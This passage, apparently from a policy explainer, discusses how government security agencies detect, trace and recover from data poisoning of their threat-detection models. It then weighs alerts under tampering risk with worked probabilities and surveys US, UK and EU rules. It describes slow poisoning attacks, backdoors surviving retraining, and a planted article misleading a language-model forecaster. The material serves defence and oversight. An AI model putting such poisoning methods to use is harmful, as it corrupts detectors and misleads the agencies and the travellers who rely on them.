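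The agency should also break down errors by source. A change in the real world will usually show up in several sources, while false data come through the ones the attacker can write to. The false warship tracks appeared in signals from shore receivers but not from satellites. A difference between sources doesn't prove an attack, because a new office may be the only one using a new program, but the agency can use it to decide whom to contact.

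Statistical drift tests compare new inputs with the training data. One kind calculates what share of the training examples in a class are at least as unusual for that class as the new case. A share of 1% means the new case is more unusual than 99% of them. Such tests can flag new malware or a broken data feed. They are a poor defence against a patient attacker if the agency recalculates the comparison after every retraining, because last month's false data then make this month's false data look ordinary.

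These checks are most useful as a condition for release. The agency trains the new model, compares it with January's, and puts it into service only if performance has not fallen by more than a stated amount on any important group of threats. This delays release by perhaps a day or two, and occasionally longer while someone investigates a harmless change.

### Recovering from an attack

If the agency finds on 10 June that its detector has been missing the ring's tool, it can recover in five steps.

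1. **Contain the damage.** Cancel the next retraining, stop taking data from suspect sources, and change any passwords that may have been stolen. Save copies of the current model, data and logs before correcting anything, because they are the evidence.
2. **Fall back to an earlier model.** Choose one from before the damage began, and check that its file matches a hash recorded when it was made.
3. **Trace the poison.** Work back from the known failures to the training examples that caused them.
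4. **Remove or correct those examples and retrain.** Test the new model on the failures that exposed the attack as well as on the fixed test set.
5. **Review the decisions made in the meantime.** Find out what the poisoned model missed and who acted on its output.

The table supports using January's model for the second step. February's model already detected fewer variants, so the false data probably began to arrive in January or earlier. The January model was not trained on threats that have appeared since, so there is reason to run it alongside the June model and investigate anything either one flags. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this can at most double the number of false alarms. If the poisoning predates the agency's oldest saved model, the agency has no safe model to restore and has to rely on fixed rules and extra analysts.

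The third step is called poison forensics. It has an advantage over sanitisation because it starts from a confirmed wrong prediction. In sanitisation, the defender has to look for suspect examples without knowing what they are meant to do. With the append-only record of changes that the NSA and its partners recommend, the agency can group its training examples by source, submitter and date. It can then retrain the detector without one group at a time and see whether it catches the tool again. Three sources and six months of data would require 18 retrainings, one for each source in each month.

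Removing any large group of training data changes a model somewhat, so the agency should also remove random groups of the same size for comparison. If the attacker used two sources, removing only one may leave enough poison for the error to persist. Starting with data that analysts have checked and adding one group at a time is more likely to expose both sources. The NSA and its partners accept that an organisation may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant, but an agency that deletes January's records in May can't trace an attack that started in January.

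The fifth step can take the most work. Between 1 February and 10 June, a network with a million connections a day carries about 130 million. Running the rebuilt detector on all of them would produce around 130,000 false alarms, so analysts could start with the connections that the rebuilt detector flags and the poisoned one passed. If there are 20 a day, they have 2,600 to read. The agency should also tell any partner that received its verdicts, because the partner may have trained on them.

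### Whether removing the data undoes the damage

Once a model has learned from false examples, deleting them from storage or collecting more clean data does not repair it. The NSA and its partners point out that adding enough clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones works only during training.

Retraining from scratch on data without the poison removes the poison's direct influence, but some damage can remain, as it did when Bena and colleagues deleted mislabelled spam instead of correcting the labels. The agency also needs to start from a clean model, because a backdoor in the starting model can survive further training.

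Boiling-frog poisoning also leaves real attacks in the training data. The detector for each period decides which data are normal enough to train the next one, and a poisoned detector admits attacks that a clean one would have excluded. Removing only the attacker's junk traffic would leave those attacks in place, so the agency should use the older model to rescreen everything collected since January.

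Some detectors may recover on their own once the false data stop. The PCA detector learned only from the previous week, so a week of clean traffic would probably remove most of the effect. Kravchik and colleagues likewise expect normal drift in a plant to eventually make old poisoned data ineffective. A detector trained on several years of records would not recover this way.

Xiang and colleagues' tests on forecasting models showed that fine-tuning is a less reliable repair than full retraining. Removing the effect of false examples exactly takes less computation in a partitioned ensemble, because each example affects only one of its models. If tracing finds 54 false examples in an ensemble of 250 models, the agency has to retrain at most 54 of them.

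If a language-model forecaster has retrieved a planted article from its archive, its operators can recover by deleting the article and running the question again, as long as nobody has trained the next model on the archive.

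## Deciding how far a government agency can rely on the output

An agency usually has to act on an alert, or ignore it, before anyone knows whether the data behind it were clean. How much it should trust the alert depends on what action would follow. A false alert that only adds a connection to an analyst's list wastes a few minutes, but one that keeps a traveller off a plane or sends soldiers to a border does much more harm.

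### What governments report using

US civilian agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The main civilian agency for cyber defence is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In an undated list, CISA describes models that search terabytes of network data a day and raise extra alerts for its analysts, and a model that looks for anomalies on critical infrastructure networks. It also describes a dashboard in its operations centre that recommends courses of action based on sensor data and on press and partner reports, so its inputs include material that an outsider could fake. All of these were at the "initiation" stage when CISA wrote the list, so an assessor shouldn't assume that staff use them every day.

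One system on the list was already running. It helps score threat indicators, such as hostile addresses, that organisations share through CISA. Each indicator can include the sender's confidence in it and a separate opinion on whether other sources corroborate it. This design is sensible because an attacker who submits a false indicator can claim complete confidence in it but can't easily make other organisations' records match.

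Border and aviation screening affects people more directly. Law enforcement was the most common use of AI at DHS in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In July 2026 the department listed more than 50 uses with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), by the trade news site FedScoop. The Transportation Security Administration began using a screening tool called Answer Engine that June. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had just retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people awaiting immigration decisions were to abscond.

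Intelligence warning barely appears in these lists, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish them. Other sources provide some information. For example, Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* says the US Army analyses satellite images and drone footage with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army.

Conflict forecasting is more open. Germany's foreign ministry, for example, has built an early-warning tool called PREVIEW. A high-risk forecast probably leads officials to discuss a country sooner, rather than triggering an automatic response.

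None of these public descriptions gives the system's accuracy under attack. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the department's 2024 inventory included good questions about impact but often omitted the answers. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the Justice Department's list in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, saying that readers can't tell how good the systems are or who stress-tests them.

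### Which rules are binding

The most detailed official advice on poisoned data also has the least legal force. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and other partners published it in May 2025 for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations "are encouraged to adopt" measures such as signing data and tracking its origin (NSA, 2025), but agencies are not required to follow the advice.

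Civilian agencies must follow *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that crime forecasts, weapons detection and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country are high-impact. The agency must test such a system before using it, have someone outside the development team review its impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal. If a system didn't comply by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop using it unless its chief AI officer granted a written waiver.

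The OMB memo has gaps that matter to an assessor of security prediction systems. It doesn't cover AI used as part of a national security system, and its rules for high-impact AI exempt intelligence agencies and limited pilots. Although OMB lists deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs as a source of risk, its definition of AI risk leaves out the security of the data that a model learns from or reads. An agency could plausibly complete every required step without testing a poisoned copy of its model.

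Defence has its own rules under the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law that Congress passed in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on gaps in existing protection, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

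The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), named data poisoning outright. That section tells the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it through procurement rules, so contractors have no duty under it until those rules exist. The Pentagon must also weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefit. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning under Section 1512, but the words are in Section 1513.)

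Congress may add to this. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, which isn't law, would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October 2026, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House text with a Senate committee's version.

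The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers national security systems. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and requires AI in these systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to produce standard methods for testing the systems. The White House can review the methods before publication, so outsiders may not see all of them.

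The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes advice, its principles for the security of machine learning, which appear in CISA's *Partner AI Publications* and have no legal force of their own. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and more explicit. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. The high-risk list includes systems that assess the security risk posed by a person entering a member state. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover most intelligence warning.

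### What auditors and reporters found

Compliance with the OMB memo has been uneven. For the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems. DHS and the Justice Department had posted no update. The Energy Department had reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the rules.

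In the July update from DHS, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had previously published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. The Transportation Security Administration listed an appeal process for Answer Engine as not applicable. An assessor should therefore compare successive versions of an inventory, since the latest may contain less information than the one before.

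The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined AI for cybersecurity at DHS and made eight recommendations. These included checking the accuracy of the department's AI inventory, documenting its data sources and making sure the data are reliable. DHS agreed with all eight. But GAO applied its detailed checks to only one tool, which removes personal information from threat reports before CISA shares them. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how well DHS detects threats, and even less of how well it does so under attack.

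Agencies may also lack the staff to check how well an AI system works. Officials told GAO that they had limited access to data scientists and other experts who could judge a vendor's proposal or measure a system's performance, according to ExecutiveGov. Meanwhile, agencies reported more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

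### What makes government different

Unlike most attackers on record, a foreign intelligence service can spend years on one operation, recruit an employee, and wait for the one day when a false answer matters.

Secrecy makes false data harder to catch. The NSA and its partners advise agencies to classify a system's output at the same level as its input. This protects sources, but it also limits who can check a warning. For example, a liaison officer who knows that a barracks has been empty since spring may never see a secret alert about troops leaving it, and so could not point out the error.

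Agencies also buy from the same companies. FedScoop reported that Palantir, which owns the Army's Maven system, first appeared in the DHS inventory in the 2025 edition. The two departments may not share a model or any data, but someone should check. If two agencies subscribe to the same threat feed, one false entry can produce two warnings, and a minister who reads both may think one confirms the other. Antivirus companies created the same false appearance of agreement when they copied one another's verdicts.

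Confirmed outcomes are scarce. An office that records five border clashes a year needs 20 years to collect 100, which is only enough for a rough measure of recall. Some outcomes never become clear. If a government sends observers because of a forecast and no clash follows, the observers may have prevented one, or none may have been coming.

False alarms at a border also harm people who did nothing wrong and often can't see the evidence against them. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 is a real threat, and a screening system has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Then only about one alert in 1,100 is correct, and the system wrongly stops about 10,000 people for every million it screens.

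### How much one alert is worth

In a less extreme example, 1% of the cases an agency screens are real threats. With the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, 0.9% of all cases are threats that raise an alert and 0.99% are false alarms. An alert therefore has about a 48% chance of being a real threat, and many agencies would act on those odds.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that an adversary is forcing the alert whatever the truth. Write a for the chance of a forced alert, with r for recall and f for the false-positive rate as before. The chance of an alert is

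a + (1 − a)r if the threat is real, and a + (1 − a)f if it is not.

With these numbers, that gives 90.5% and 5.95%. The chance that an alert is real is then

0.01 × 0.905 / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.0595),

or about 13%. A 5% risk does so much damage because alerts are otherwise rare. Without interference, fewer than 2% of cases raise one, so once an alert has arrived, the chance that somebody forced it is about 74%.

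Buying a more accurate detector hardly helps, because an attacker could still force its output. Even a detector that made errors only when attacked would leave the chance at about 17%.

If nobody had tampered with the feed and the system's errors were independent, a second alert from the same feed would raise the chance of a real threat from 48% to 99%. But an adversary who controls the feed can force two alerts as easily as one, so at a 5% risk of tampering, the second alert raises the chance only from 13% to 14%. The last column of the table shows the effect of a second alert from an equally accurate source that the adversary can't reach.

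| Chance of a forced alert | One alert | Two alerts from the same feed | One alert and an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 45% | 98% |
| 5% | 13% | 14% | 93% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 80% |

The independent source doesn't have to be very good. Suppose an official telephones the district, and such calls confirm 60% of real threats and 10% of false ones. At a 5% risk of tampering, a confirmation still raises the chance that the threat is real from 13% back to 48%.

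To decide whether two sources are independent, the assessor should ask what an adversary would have to control to fake both. Two newspapers that repeat one news agency's report count as one source, and so do two detectors trained on the same antivirus labels. Satellite and shore signals that track the same ship count as two sources, unless the ship itself is broadcasting false information.

The 5% is better understood as a judgement about the case at hand than as a rate across all cases. If an adversary forced alerts in 5% of all cases, the agency would notice, because alerts would rise from about 190 to about 680 in every 10,000 cases. The judgement depends on who could write to the feed and who would gain from a false alarm that day. Nobody can measure it precisely, so the agency should try several values. If its decision is the same at 0.1% and at 20%, it doesn't need to agree on a figure.

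The absence of an alert needs the same treatment. Without interference, a case that raises no alert has about a 0.1% chance of being a real threat. If the people behind real threats can suppress half of the alerts that would have exposed them, the system catches 45% of threats instead of 90%. The chance that a case without an alert is a real threat still rises only to about 0.56%, because threats are rare.

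### What a human reviewer adds

Under OMB's rules, a system can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency therefore can't avoid those rules by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which is how officials often answer such worries.

People can defer too much to a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid did not report, and did worse on the monitoring task than people without the aid. They also followed some of the aid's wrong advice, even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

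The evidence is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign in experiments in the Netherlands that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can also defer too much to experts, and neither experiment tested reviewers against an adversary who had forged the evidence.

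Forged evidence is the harder problem, even for a reviewer who exercises independent judgment. Suppose she upholds 95% of real alerts and dismisses 80% of honest false alarms. With no tampering, her approval raises the probability that an alert is real from 48% to 81%, which makes the review well worth doing. But if she sees only the records the model saw, and the adversary has made them convincing, she might dismiss only 20% of the alerts the adversary forced. At a 5% risk of tampering, her approval then raises the probability only from 13% to 17%. Her review is much more useful if she can telephone someone, pull a record from another system or order a search.

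An agency can test how well its reviewers catch the model's errors by adding known false alarms to their queue, some with forged supporting records, and counting how many they dismiss. It should also give them real threats that the model failed to flag, because reviewers who see only alerts can't catch the threats it misses. Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the model's answer may make them defer to it less, though it slows the queue. If reviewers approve nearly every planted error, the agency should treat the model's alerts as unreviewed.

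### When to act, when to check and when to withdraw

Whether 13% is enough depends on the costs. Write p for the chance that the threat is real, B for the harm that acting on a real threat prevents, and C for the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (B + C).

If a missed threat does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the probability of a threat is above 1%, and an alert is enough even at a 20% risk of tampering. If a missed threat does only four times as much harm, the threshold is 20%. The agency would then act if the probability of a threat were 48% but not if it were 13%. In that case the decision depends on the risk of tampering, so the agency needs another source of evidence.

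The agency should calculate these figures before an alert arrives, using the recall and false-positive rates it measured when testing the system under attack. The table lists the resulting rules.

| What the agency knows | What it should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting is worthwhile even at the highest plausible risk of tampering, and staff can quickly undo a mistake | Act automatically, up to a fixed number of times an hour | Hold a suspicious connection for ten minutes |
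| The decision changes with the risk of tampering, or a mistake would seriously harm someone or be hard to undo | Require an independent source first | Refuse a traveller entry, or send troops to a district |
| Under attack, the system does worse than the method that would replace it, or nobody can establish how it performs | Withdraw it from decisions | Return to fixed rules and spot checks |

The hourly limit on automatic actions matters because an adversary may want to trigger them, for example to block so many connections that customs officers lose access to their own systems.

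Waiting for a second source can also be dangerous. If a forecast gives two days' warning of a raid and confirmation takes three, an agency that always waits for confirmation will act too late. While it looks for confirmation, the agency can take steps that it would not regret if the warning proved false, such as putting observers on standby or asking a neighbouring post to report twice a day. An adversary can still exhaust the staff with repeated false warnings, so the agency should track how much staff time and money these steps use.

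Withdrawing a system can also harm people if its replacement finds fewer threats. Among 10,000 cases with 100 real threats, the example system raises about 190 alerts and finds 90 threats. Checking 190 cases at random would find about two. If adversaries suppress half of the alerts on real threats, the system still finds 45. An agency whose older rules find 30 would miss at least 15 more threats by going back to them. If the older rules find 60, they should replace the model, though analysts could still read its alerts as tips.

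These counts do not reflect how serious each threat is. The people who can suppress an alert are probably better organised, so the 45 threats that the system still finds may be the less serious half. The agency therefore has reason to spend some of its checks on randomly chosen cases that raised no alert, even though each of these checks is much less likely to find anything. They are also the only way for the agency to learn what its system misses.

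OMB requires agencies to plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, but lets a chief AI officer waive a rule that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency whose staff have forgotten how to work without its model will easily meet that condition. It could avoid this dependence by switching the model off for a day every few months and having staff screen cases by the older method, which would also show how many threats that method finds.
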